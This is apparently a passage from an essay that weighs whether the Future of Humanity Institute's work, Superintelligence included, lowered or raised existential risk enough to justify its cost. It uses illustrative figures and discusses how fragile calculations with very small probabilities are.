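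The cost therefore matters much less than whether FHI's work raised or lowered risk. Under the invented figures used earlier, *Superintelligence* lowered net risk by 0.06 percentage points if it had a 20% chance of being decisive for OpenAI, and raised it by the same amount if the chance was 30%. Either change is nearly a thousand times the size of the reduction needed to repay £20 million. If effects of that size are realistic, donors should have put more effort into finding out whether FHI's work was dangerous than into finding out whether it was good value.

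Counting future generations does not help, because it multiplies the benefit and the harm by the same enormous number.

### Why the sums are fragile

Nobody can observe a change of one in 1.6 million in the risk of extinction. The probabilities in these calculations are guesses, and the arguments behind them may contain mistakes. *Probing the Improbable*, a paper by FHI's own researchers, raises this objection to very small probabilities.

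Suppose an evaluator calculates that FHI cut the risk by one in a million, which would be more than enough to break even. But there is a 10% chance that the evaluator's reasoning is wrong, and in that case FHI raised the risk by one in 100,000. The expected reduction is

0.9 × 0.000001 − 0.1 × 0.00001 = −0.0000001

so on balance FHI did slight harm. The careful calculation contributed less to this answer than the rough guess about what happens if the calculation is mistaken.

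The result also depends on how much risk there was to reduce. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. If every such catastrophe killed everyone, FHI would have had to remove only one part in 270,000 of that risk to repay its cost. If the true risk was one in 10,000, it would have had to remove one part in 160, which is a lot for a group of 40 people. If the risk was one in ten million, FHI could have eliminated it and still not have broken even against a global health charity. Informed people disagree about the risk by at least this much.

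The easiest version of the test has a different weakness, because almost any organisation in the field could pass it. A think tank that persuaded one minister to stockpile better masks might plausibly claim to have cut the risk by one in 1.6 million, so passing it gives a donor no reason to prefer FHI. The stricter test compares FHI with other work on existential risk, but it requires a figure for how much a million pounds spent elsewhere reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that either.
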